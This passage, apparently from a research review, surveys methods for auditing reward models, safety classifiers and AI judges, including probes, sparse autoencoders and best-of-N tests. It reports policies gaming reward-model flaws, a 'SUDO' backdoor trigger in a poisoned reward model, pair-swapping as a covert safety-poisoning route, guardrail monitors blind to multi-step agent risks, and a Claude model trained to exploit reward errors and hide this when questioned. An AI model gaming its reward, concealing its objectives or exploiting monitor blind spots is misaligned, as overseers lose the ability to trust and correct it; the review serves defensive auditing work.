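|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
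| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, more than half of each improvement also appeared in the control, so that part didn't depend on the explanations. The evidence for the targeted repair is stronger on JudgeBiasBench, where the repair improved FsfairX by 5.3 points more than the control did, and RM-Mistral by 4.4 points more. For Skywork, the strongest of the three models at the start, the extra gain was less than half a point on both benchmarks. He et al. didn't test whether policies trained with the repaired reward models behave better.

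### Editing the rubric

Developers could try to remove an unwanted preference by deleting the matching line from a readable rubric, such as one about accepting the user's premise, and training on the judge's scores instead of the reward model's. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably such edits work or whether they lead to better policies. They propose training policies against edited rubrics and checking that the targeted behaviour changes without new faults. They also acknowledge that one rubric per domain may be too coarse when the domain includes texts as different as sales reports and legal documents.

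Edits that look harmless can drastically change a judge's standard. Asgari and colleagues asked Claude models to review a working checklist for ambiguities and gaps. The revised version added requirements that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing each problem, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Across their experiments, the reviewers deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught and only 2 had contributed to failing a correct answer. Asgari and colleagues also cite Ding and colleagues, who found that edits that passed the usual validation shifted a judge's preferences on other material by up to 27.9%.

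Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *From Constitutions to Control*, the closest work to the experiment that Sodhi and colleagues propose. They started from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude instead of a reward model. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 separately scored behaviours, and used 89 of them. The reward was a weighted sum of the scores, with initial weights fitted to an AI judge's rankings. They then changed selected weights, picked the answer with the highest reward for each prompt, and trained three open models on those answers.

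The weights revealed at least one fault. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted reward favoured sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. When the researchers penalised sycophancy instead, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it. The effect carried over from poems and maths solutions to arguments, which the training had not included. Other edits had drawbacks. Raising the weight on helpfulness, for example, also produced more harmful answers.

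Gaebler and colleagues warn that training could push a model towards faults that the rubric omits. They also chose answers from a fixed pool, so their results don't show what happens when a policy keeps generating new answers to raise its score.

In one of their experiments, they added gender bias to preference labels and fitted both ordinary and rubric-based reward models to them. As the bias increased, policies trained with the ordinary reward models recommended more stereotypical jobs, while those trained with the rubric-based ones barely changed. The rubric recorded whether people of different genders were treated differently, but not which gender benefited, so it could express little of the bias. This is an advantage in training, but an auditor who relied on such a rubric to describe the ordinary reward model could miss a bias that model had learned.

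### Checking a rubric against the reward model

The most direct way to check the rubric is to test each line as a prediction of how the reward model scores answers. For example, the rubric for ordinary users implies that the reward model scores an answer higher if it accepts a false premise. An auditor could test this with pairs of answers that differ only in whether they accept the premise. Sodhi and colleagues report no such tests of their rubrics. The auditor should also compare the judge with the reward model on optimised outputs, because a rubric fitted to ordinary answers may no longer match the reward model once a policy has learned to write unusual ones.

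People also have to understand the rubric well enough to use it. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, tested this with written rules for two safety classifiers, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard. Their method first explains individual verdicts, then merges the explanations into general rules. One explanation might be that a classifier flagged a question about preparing fish because of the phrase "cut off" and despite the cooking context.

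The rules matched 57% to 98% of the classifiers' verdicts, depending on the classifier and the dataset. Some of the highest figures came from datasets that contain only harmful prompts, where a rule that flagged everything would also do well. In a study with 18 participants, those who had read the rules predicted a classifier's verdicts correctly 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had read another method's explanations and about 50% for guessing.

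## Looking inside the scorer

Paired tests, searches for bad inputs and written rubrics all use a scorer's inputs and outputs. An auditor who has the weights can also study the activations in between. Reward models suit this kind of inspection better than chatbots because they output a single number. The auditor can change something inside the network and measure how far the score moves, whereas the same change in a chatbot could affect hundreds of words in different ways.

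In many reward models, as in the final layer of a safety classifier, the last step is a weighted sum of the final activations h:

r = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. A direction p is a pattern of change in the activations, such as the first number rising a lot while the second falls a little. Moving the activations one unit along p changes the score by w · p. If w · p is zero, the direction has no effect on the score, however much information it carries about the answer. An auditor therefore has to find out both what information the activations contain and how much of it affects the score.

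### Finding a direction and removing it

A linear probe is a direction that separates inputs with some feature from inputs without it. Fein and colleagues built their probes from averages. To find the direction for length, they took the final activations for many long and many short answers, averaged each group and subtracted:

p = (mean h of long answers − mean h of short answers), scaled to length 1

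The product p · h then measures how far a new answer lies along this direction, and the auditor can subtract that part:

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, nothing is left along p. Putting h′ into the formula for the score gives

r′ = r − α (p · h)(w · p)

The correction is largest for answers that lie far along the direction, and it is zero if the score never depended on it. As a toy example, take a reward model with only two activations, one for correctness with a weight of 2 and one for length with a weight of −1:

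| Answer | Correctness, length | Score | Score with length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 4, 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Correct and long | 4, 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Wrong and short | 2.5, 1 | 4 | 5 |

The wrong answer initially scores higher than the long correct one, but after the repair both correct answers score higher than the wrong one. Real networks spread each feature over many activations, so the auditor needs the averages to find that feature's direction.

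### Newer reward models that penalise length

Fein and colleagues inspected five reward models. Three come from Skywork's second series, including the Llama-based one with the triple-space bias, and one comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The fifth is older and uses DeBERTa, a much smaller language model.

For each school maths question, the researchers collected a correct answer (averaging 171 words), a wrong answer (184) and a padded version of the correct answer (477). A reward model passes if it scores the correct answer above the wrong one. If length didn't affect the scores, the model would pass equally often with the original and padded correct answers.

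| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins | Long one wins after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

Only the oldest model, DeBERTa, has the familiar bias towards long answers. The four newer ones penalise length so much that they often score a wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to stop them favouring long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Removing the length direction recovered most of the loss in three of the four, but the gain for Skywork's Llama model was too small to rule out chance. Removing it from DeBERTa showed that the model's 84% had come from length, because it then did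 no better than guessing.

The padded answers were nearly three times as long as the originals, a bigger difference than reward models usually encounter. In a more realistic test, each reward model picked the best of 64 ordinary answers to a maths question. Removing the length direction raised the average accuracy of the picks from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. Accuracy for the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points, and their scores in this test had hardly depended on length even before the removal.

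### Hedged answers

The researchers also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated directly. Across four sets of questions, hedging lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 9 points for DeBERTa and between 23 and 31 for the others. After the researchers removed the hedging direction, hedging changed each model's average accuracy by at most 4 points, and slightly raised it for two of the five.

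A good reward model should prefer the direct version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. Skywork's Llama model almost always preferred the direct version. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, it did so for 99.7% of the questions it got right, meaning it had ranked the correct answer first, and 98.6% of those it got wrong. Removing the penalty on hedging lowered these figures to 65% and 34%, so the activations contained some information about whether the answer was right, which the penalty had masked. But the model now prefers the hedged version of about a third of the answers it gets right.

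Removing confidence directions can also destroy useful information, as a related experiment shows. The researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. For Skywork's larger Qwen model, removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For its Llama model, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal (α = 0.5) left it unchanged. A developer therefore has to choose α for each reward model using labelled examples.

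None of these repairs reduced general accuracy much. The average loss on RewardBench 2 was about one point or less. Fein and colleagues counted a repair as harmless if it lowered the score by less than 5 points, which is a lenient standard because the top five models on the leaderboard were only about 5 points apart.

### Biases that removal did not fix

Removal only partly fixed position bias. The researchers moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions from A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. On maths questions, removal cut the standard deviation from 28 points to 4 for DeBERTa, but left it at about 8 for Skywork's Llama model.

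Sycophancy was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues tested it by adding a user's guess at the answer to each question. When the guess was wrong, the five reward models switched to it on 24% to 63% of the questions they had got right without it. Removing a direction for agreement should have reduced this without losing the benefit of correct guesses. On maths questions, the Ai2 model instead followed wrong guesses more often (89%, up from 76%), and correct guesses fixed far fewer of its errors (28%, down from 96%). On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, Skywork's larger Qwen model followed fewer wrong guesses (16%, down from 37%), but it also benefited much less from correct ones (17%, down from 57%).

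Agreeing with a user who is right seems to look much the same inside these models as agreeing with one who is wrong. A linear classifier trained to tell the two apart reached an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. One trained to tell long answers from short ones reached 0.84 to 1.00.

Fein and colleagues put model style in the same category, but with weaker evidence. They measured how predictable 4,800 answers were to each of ten language models, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Some of these higher scores may be deserved, since text that is predictable to a good language model may also be better. The researchers argue that style is too entangled with content to be removed with a single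 direction, but they support this with reasoning and a separability test rather than an attempted repair. In that test, a linear classifier could barely distinguish the styles after one direction was removed, as also happened with length.

### Splitting activations into features

An auditor can build a probe only for a feature they have thought of. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of candidate features without such a list. It is a small network that takes the activations x from one layer and re-expresses them as a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero. In a common version,

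z = TopK(E(x − c))

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are tables of learned numbers and c is a learned constant. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, each feature tends to respond to something that recurs in text, such as a web address. To name a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common.

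*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 blog post, is an early application of sparse autoencoders to a reward model. The model had about 7 billion parameters, and the autoencoders found 32,000 features in each of six layers. Removing the features one at a time to measure their effects on the reward would have taken too long, so the author used gradients to estimate every feature's effect, then measured the top 300 directly.

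Many of the important features were crude. Some lowered the reward for web addresses or for "I don't know". Others raised it when the chatbot told the user "You're right" or answered a thank-you. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its score. A reader of the post searched the training data and found a likely cause of the penalty on web addresses. Only the rejected answer contained a web address in 940 pairs, and only the preferred answer did in 199. The reward model had learned a real pattern in people's choices, but that pattern is a poor rule for judging answers.

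In most of the experiments, removing these features closed only part of the gap in reward. For web addresses, even removing the top five didn't close it. So an autoencoder can identify some causes of a score and miss others. The reward model was also old and trained on inconsistent data, and the author expected a ChatGPT reward model to have fewer such faults.

### Tracing features back to the training data

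Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used autoencoder features to find the training examples that shape a reward model's treatment of harmful requests. They trained two small reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs about safety, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations of each. For each feature i they compared its total strength in preferred answers, h⁺, with its total strength in rejected answers, h⁻:

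s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, prevents rarely active features from getting extreme values of s. If h⁺ is 300, h⁻ is 100 and C is 100, then s is 0.4. GPT-4o then rated the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative s, which left 32 features. Human raters gave the same rating as GPT-4o for over 80% of a random sample of 500 features.

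The researchers used the 32 features to find the pairs that taught safety most strongly. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs and trained new reward models. For comparison, they swapped random pairs and pairs with a large gap in reward. These are the results for the larger model, which originally scored 94.9% on safety questions and 89.1% on ordinary chat:

| How the swapped pairs were chosen | Safety, 0.5% swapped | Chat, 0.5% swapped | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped |
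|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 94.7% | 90.2% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| By gap in reward | 93.2% | 86.6% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| By safety features | 86.9% | 90.8% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Swapping about 500 well-chosen pairs lowered the safety score by 8 points and left the chat score unchanged, so the features pick out data that matter specifically for safety. The experiment also shows how a malicious data supplier could do damage that a test of general chat ability would not detect.

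Using the features to clean the data helped less. Shi and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed least to learning safety, and safety accuracy rose by at most 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. When they removed pairs at random, the smaller model's accuracy varied between 91.2% and 93.0%, so chance could account for part of such small gains.

The top-ranked feature shows how hard it is to name features accurately. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material. But its s is +0.59, so it was much more active in the answers people preferred. If the description were right, people would have preferred the harmful answers. The feature more likely responds to harmful topics in general, including when a careful refusal discusses them. An auditor who relied on the name could conclude that the reward model favours harmful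 content.

### A reward model built from features

The autoencoders in these studies analyse a finished reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made one part of the reward model itself. Their design, SARM, takes the first half of a language model, converts its activations into features and discards the other half. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

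r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

In the largest version, M is about 65,000, but fewer than 200 features can be active for any one answer, so an auditor can list everything that contributed to a score. Developers can also edit the weights. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety-related feature, the scores of good answers to safety questions went up, and the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. They didn't test whether a policy trained on the edited scores would be safer.

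SARM's transparent design didn't reduce its accuracy. It scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for a conventional Skywork reward model trained on the same preference data. SARM is no longer competitive with the best models. Skywork's newer Llama model scored 89.4% in Fein and colleagues' tests, though it was trained on different data.

The feature names are again the weak point. GPT-4o linked feature 60427, which has a positive weight, to privacy and ethical considerations. Of the three example passages, one warns against asking for sensitive information by email, another proposes a discussion of equality and respect, and the third is a stock closing line inviting further questions. If the feature also rewards polite endings, its name hides a bias of the same kind as the bonus for "Hope this helps!" that a paired test found in another Skywork model. The training procedure may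 contribute to such mixtures, because Zhang and colleagues kept the autoencoder fixed while they trained the layers that feed into it. A feature may therefore no longer respond to quite what it did when the autoencoder learned it.

### Detecting reversed preferences

Features can also serve as an alarm. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies three kinds of change that should not affect a reward model's preference but can reverse it. In the first, GPT-4o paraphrased both answers until the preference flipped. In the second, the researchers added a warning to the better answer and a reassuring sentence to the worse one. In the third, they put a backdoor trigger, the word "SUDO", at the end of the prompt. This trigger works only on a reward model trained on poisoned data.

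They then trained a small classifier to distinguish reversed pairs from untouched ones, using either the raw activations or autoencoder features. They also tried two repairs: suppressing the features that were unusually active in altered inputs, and learning a correction to the score from all the features. These are the results for the poisoned reward model on a dataset about harmlessness:

| Change | Detected from raw activations | Detected from features | Restored by suppression | Restored by correction |
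|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 51% | 93% | 35% | 27% |
| Added sentences | 74% | 98% | 50% | 92% |
| Backdoor trigger | 54% | 93% | 95% | 21% |

The first two columns give the detector's accuracy, where guessing would score about 50%. The last two give the share of reversed preferences that the repair corrected. Suppression worked very well on the backdoor, probably because the trigger activates a few specific features. Paraphrasing affects many features slightly, so it was easy to detect but hard to undo. Suppression tuned for paraphrases also lowered the RewardBench 2 score of one Skywork model from 83% to 60%.

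These detectors are less useful for finding an unknown backdoor than the 93% suggests. The researchers trained a separate detector for each kind of change on examples of that change, so they already had the trigger. The detectors could not find a backdoor built with the cryptographic methods that defeat white-box inspection. They may also have reached their high accuracy on paraphrases by recognising GPT-4o's style rather than instability, because the untouched pairs contain original text and the reversed ones contain GPT-4o's rewrites.

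### Quality or completeness

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) checked their own results for a mistake of this kind. They wanted to find features of good mathematical reasoning, so they took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a public collection produced during reinforcement learning. They then trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations as it processed these solutions. Their method of comparing features in high- and low-scoring text is close to the one in SAFER, although they did not inspect a reward model.

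The features that differed most between good and bad solutions separated the two groups with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters and 0 means complete overlap. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers picked the features that separated the groups and then measured the separation on the same data.

The researchers then tried to separate the groups without using activations. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases reached an AUC of 0.75 on new solutions. They reached about 0.70 using only a solution's length, whether its reasoning section was closed, and whether it put a final answer in a box. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. Many "good reasoning" features may therefore have responded only to whether a solution was finished.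 An autoencoder that another team had trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups at all.

The same check would be worth running on other inspections. Shi and colleagues compared their method of choosing training pairs with choosing them at random or by reward, but a count of refusal phrases might have found many of the same pairs. If such a count does as well as the features, the auditor has learned little from looking inside the model.

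### Parts that come with names

Some reward models have parts that their developers named in advance. ArmoRM, an open model built on Llama 3, has 19 outputs. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists helpfulness, correctness and verbosity among them. A second component, the gate, reads the prompt and decides how much each output counts. Leaving aside a further correction step, the total is

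r = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g₁₉r₁₉

where the r's are the outputs and the g's are the gate's weights, which add up to 1. If the weight on correctness is 0.3 for a medical question and 0.05 for a request for a poem, the same one-point rise in correctness adds 0.3 to one total and 0.05 to the other. The developers of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, point out that no single direction describes how ArmoRM arrives at its score. Their library lets auditors examine the 19 outputs separately or use the average of their directions as an approximation.

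A good total does not show that the outputs' names are right, even though the names seem to explain each score. If someone swapped the labels "helpfulness" and "correctness" on two of the outputs, every total would stay the same, so a benchmark that uses totals could not reveal the mistake. ArmoRM scores 66.5% on RewardBench 2, where random scores would be expected to get 25% on most of the test, but this result is evidence only about the sum. The gate can also hide a poor output by giving it little weight.

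Testing each output on ordinary preference pairs doesn't solve the problem either. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) notes that better answers tend to be better in several ways at once. An output called "correctness" that really measured general quality would therefore pick the preferred answer most of the time and seem correctly named. Conversely, an output that measured verbosity perfectly could look useless, because people sometimes prefer the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one.

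A fair test needs pairs of responses that human raters scored very differently on one attribute and about the same on the others. The auditor should check all 19 outputs against each set of pairs, not just the output named for that attribute. If the correctness output predicts differences in helpfulness better than the helpfulness output does, a developer who raises the weight on "helpfulness" won't be rewarding exactly what that name describes.

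### Safety classifiers and AI judges

The same tools apply to safety classifiers. Their scores also typically depend on a weighted sum of the final activations, so an auditor can measure how much any direction in the last layer contributes to the verdict.

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) studies guardrail models that monitor AI agents as they use tools. An agent's actions can be unsafe together even if no single message is harmful, for example when it opens a private file and later posts a summary in a public channel. The study finds that this kind of risk can be read from the guardrails' internal activations but doesn't show in their outputs. The direction for this risk is nearly at right angles to the direction for harmful content, so a score that follows harmful content would barely respond to it (w · p is close to zero). A developer could add a probe for the missing risk without changing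 the guardrail's own verdict.

AI judges are harder to inspect. If a judge writes its reasons first, the verdict depends partly on them. Removing a direction can change the reasons, which can then change the verdict, so the auditor no longer has a simple formula for the effect.

### Inspection compared with paired tests

Both methods provide causal evidence. Removing a direction doesn't change the text, so it avoids the unwanted edits that a rewriter can make in a paired test. But it can remove more than the auditor intended, because a direction can encode more than one feature, as the confidence experiment showed.

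A reader of the 2024 blog post asked whether autoencoders were needed, since developers already look at high-scoring answers, guess what raises the score and edit the answers to check. The author replied that an autoencoder's features can reveal accidental changes in such an edit. Someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias might also delete the final full stop, and a feature for punctuation would show it. The post didn't compare how many faults the two approaches find.

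Inspection has a clearer advantage for repairs. Fein and colleagues needed 500 to about 1,200 examples per dataset for most of their directions, and no retraining. A paired test only reveals the fault, and the developer then has to collect new preference data or train the model again. These repairs by inspection still need testing in use, since removing one bias can push a policy towards another bias.

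The main limitation is that these methods require access to the model's weights. Auditors also need to check whether a feature's name is right, which they can do with an ordinary paired test. For SARM's "ethical considerations" feature, they could delete the polite closing line from a few hundred answers unrelated to ethics. If the feature becomes less active and the scores fall, the feature should be renamed.

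## Training or selecting a model against the score

Optimising a policy against a scorer can make the scorer's faults visible in the policy's behaviour. If a reward model slightly overrates flattery, a policy trained on its scores will flatter more, and an auditor can see the change by comparing the policy's answers before and after training. The auditor doesn't need to suspect a fault beforehand to find it this way. The researchers who saw a policy's answers shrink to stock phrases, for example, had not set out to test whether the judge accepted such phrases.

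The score rises during optimisation whether or not the answers improve, so the auditor needs a separate measure of quality. Lambert illustrates a substitute for human labels when they are too expensive. The auditor splits the preference data in half, trains a reward model on each half, and optimises the policy against only one of the models. If that model's score keeps rising while the other's falls, the policy is probably exploiting quirks of the first model. But a bias present in both halves, such as annotators' preference for long answers, raises both scores, so this test misses it.

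### Best-of-N and full training

Best-of-N applies this pressure with less compute than training. The auditor draws, say, 64 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, keeps the top scorer for each prompt, and checks whether these winners are longer, more confident, more flattering or less accurate than randomly chosen answers. This requires only black-box access to the scorer and a policy to draw answers from. The auditor can reuse the same 64,000 answers for every other reward model under audit and for every smaller N.

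Full training requires a separate run for each reward model, with new answers generated at each of hundreds of steps. The auditor also has to repeat each run to separate the reward model's influence from chance.

Training also pushes much harder. Researchers measure the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), it is at most

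log N − (N − 1)/N

with a natural logarithm. That is 1.8 for 16 answers, 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000. Reaching 20 would take at least 1.3 billion answers per prompt. Training has no such ceiling, and Lambert notes that it typically moves a policy much further than best-of-N does.

Best-of-N is therefore good at finding faults that a policy's ordinary answers already trigger occasionally. A quirk that occurs in one answer in 100,000 has only a 47% chance of appearing even once in the 64,000 answers, but a training run that encounters it can make it common.

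### A repair that moves the bias

Optimisation is especially useful for checking whether a repair worked. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing one bias from a reward model can push the policy towards another. Their argument starts from what training aims for, which is usually a high average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The number β sets the price of moving away from the start. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

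starting probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose a policy starts with three equally likely answers to a question. Two are calibrated, meaning that they express the right amount of confidence, and have a true reward of 1. The third is overconfident and has a true reward of 0. The reward model overrates both length and confidence. With β = 0.5, optimisation leads to these shares:

| Answer | True reward | Score | Share after optimisation | Repaired score | Share after optimisation |
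|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, short | 1 | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 10.7% |
| Calibrated, long | 1 | 2 | 86.7% | 0 | 10.7% |
| Overconfident, short | 0 | 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 78.7% |

Optimising against the original scores raises the average true reward from 0.67 to 0.88. The repair takes 2 points off the long answer, which removes the length bias completely, since the two calibrated answers now score the same. But optimising against the repaired scores gives a true reward of only 0.21. The length bias had been pushing the policy towards a good answer, and without it the bias towards confidence has the main effect on the policy.

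Lamparth and colleagues produced a similar effect in a real model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, against the Skywork reward model that has the triple-space bias, and subtracted a penalty for length:

training reward = score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

They set λ to 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of 600 steps for each value. The averages changed as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
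|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the policy states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so an auditor who checked only that and length would have judged the repair successful. We can attribute the damage to the penalty because confidence and open-question accuracy didn't change when the model was trained without it.

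How the penalty caused the damage is less clear. This reward model almost always scores a direct answer above a hedged one, so a policy that drops a hedge raises its score and uses fewer tokens. But stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and some answers may have become too short to include the necessary working. The penalty was also heavy. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens saves 2.7 points, which corresponds to a 94% preference under the Bradley–Terry rule. The reward model may not have needed the correction, since it already penalised padded answers to maths questions when Fein and colleagues inspected it.

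### Why a fixed audit set cannot certify a repair

In the three-answer example, an ordinary labelled test would have revealed the problem, because the repaired reward model scores the overconfident answer above both good ones. Auditors can't count on this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed on a fixed audit set can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias or one that overcorrects, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The result applies to accuracy, calibration, and the EPIC and STARC distances when they are computed on that set.

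The proof describes each answer by three numbers, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the score is the sum of all three, and the repair removes length from the score. The audit set, the scores and the repair stay the same throughout. Only the starting policy varies, in how strongly length goes together with confidence and with quality in the answers it tends to write. In this setting, the repair changes the optimised policy's average confidence by

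−(correlation of length with confidence)/β

and the same formula with quality gives the change in true reward. With β = 0.5, four starting policies lead to four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +1 | Success with a side effect |
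| 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.2 | Bias moved |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

Removing a reward for length helps a policy if its longer answers tend to be worse than its shorter ones, but harms it if they tend to be better. The audit set can't be used to tell which is the case, because its answers were not generated by that policy.

The label "bias moved" fits only loosely here, since confidence falls in that row, but Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another irrelevant feature as movement. The theorem doesn't depend on this definition. If that correlation is changed from 0.5 to −0.5, confidence rises by 1 instead, with the same loss of true reward.

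The result is consistent with Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models with top benchmark scores failed to improve a policy from a different lineage. There is an exception when the audit set is a random sample of the starting policy's own answers and the auditor knows β. The auditor can then reweight the sample with the exponential formula to estimate what optimisation would do. This estimate becomes unreliable in the cases where an audit matters most, when the optimised policy favours answers that are rare in the sample.

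Rankings also don't reflect the spread of the scores, which matters in training. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves further from its starting point. Repairs often change the spread as a side effect, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a repair.

### The evidence that is enough

A second theorem shows that an auditor can distinguish the outcomes by optimising one policy against the original scores and another against the repaired ones, then measuring how the two differ in true reward and in every irrelevant feature that the repair did not target. Lamparth and colleagues suggest optimising with best-of-N or a short training run, using at least two starting policies from different lineages. They want developers to track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and to estimate the true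 reward with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.

A clean result shows only that the bias has not moved to any feature on the list. The auditor still needs a reference for the true reward. The experiment with the length penalty used accuracy on trivia questions as a rough reference.

Lamparth and colleagues found this evidence in none of the 30 published works they reviewed on repairing biases in preference learning. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although in two of these the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the repair. Another twelve reported that the policy improved but tracked too few other features to show whether the bias had moved. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on a policy's true reward. Many of these repairs may work well, but the published results don't show whether they do.

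The retests used best-of-N with five reward models. One of the repairs, a length correction by Huang and colleagues, reduced the usual measure of length bias, the average correlation between score and length, from 0.32 to 0.04 across a set of general chat prompts. That figure pools answers to different prompts, though, while best-of-N and training compare answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models all favoured short answers after the repair, and length mattered more than before for three of them. On school maths questions, length mattered more for all four, but in favour of long answers. In one case, the accuracy of the selected maths answers fell by 3.6 points.

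The other retest was of the method Fein and Lamparth had helped develop, which removes directions inside reward models. The method improved true reward for four of the five reward models, but not in every setting.

### A blind auditing game

An outside auditor may have only the finished policy and have to infer flaws in the score from the policy's behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can do this. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, or penalising advice to see a doctor. They then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on artificial documents, including news articles and paper abstracts, that presented these errors as the findings of an Oxford study.

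Next, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, using a simulated reward model that had those errors. The model also began to exploit the other five, which appeared only in the documents. When a prompt contained a news article about a new reward model error, the model sometimes exploited that error too. It had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly favour. Further training taught it not to admit this under questioning.

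Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. They had to explain its odd habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the habit to the reward model errors and find more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Total researcher hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | An autoencoder feature for reward model biases | 1.5 |
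| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviours, then a similar feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no autoencoders | Writing the start of the model's answer, then searching the data for keywords | 10 |
| 4 | Queries to the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The hours for the successful teams measure how long they took to discover that the model had information about reward model errors. The rest was then easy, because the model would list all 52 when asked about the Oxford study. Team 4, which found fewer than 15% of the behaviours, could in principle have asked about the study too, but never learned that it existed.

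Access to the training data probably made the biggest difference. Team 3 succeeded by searching the data. It also had the weights, but in practice it only queried the model, as Team 4 did. Four results are too few to be sure, because the teams also differed in size and background, and only Team 4 came from outside Anthropic. The autoencoders may have mattered less than Team 1's speed suggests. Marks and colleagues later showed that an ordinary search by meaning, using the prompts that had worked for Teams 1 and 2, would have found the same documents.

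The game was easier than auditing a real reward model in one respect, because some documents in the main data collection, about one in 10,000, explicitly described the errors. Real reward models pick up their faults from patterns in human choices, and no document lists them. Team 4 had only the policy's behaviour to go on, so its position was closer to that of an outside auditor. The game was harder than usual in another respect, because the policy had been trained to conceal why it behaved as it did, and most policies have not.

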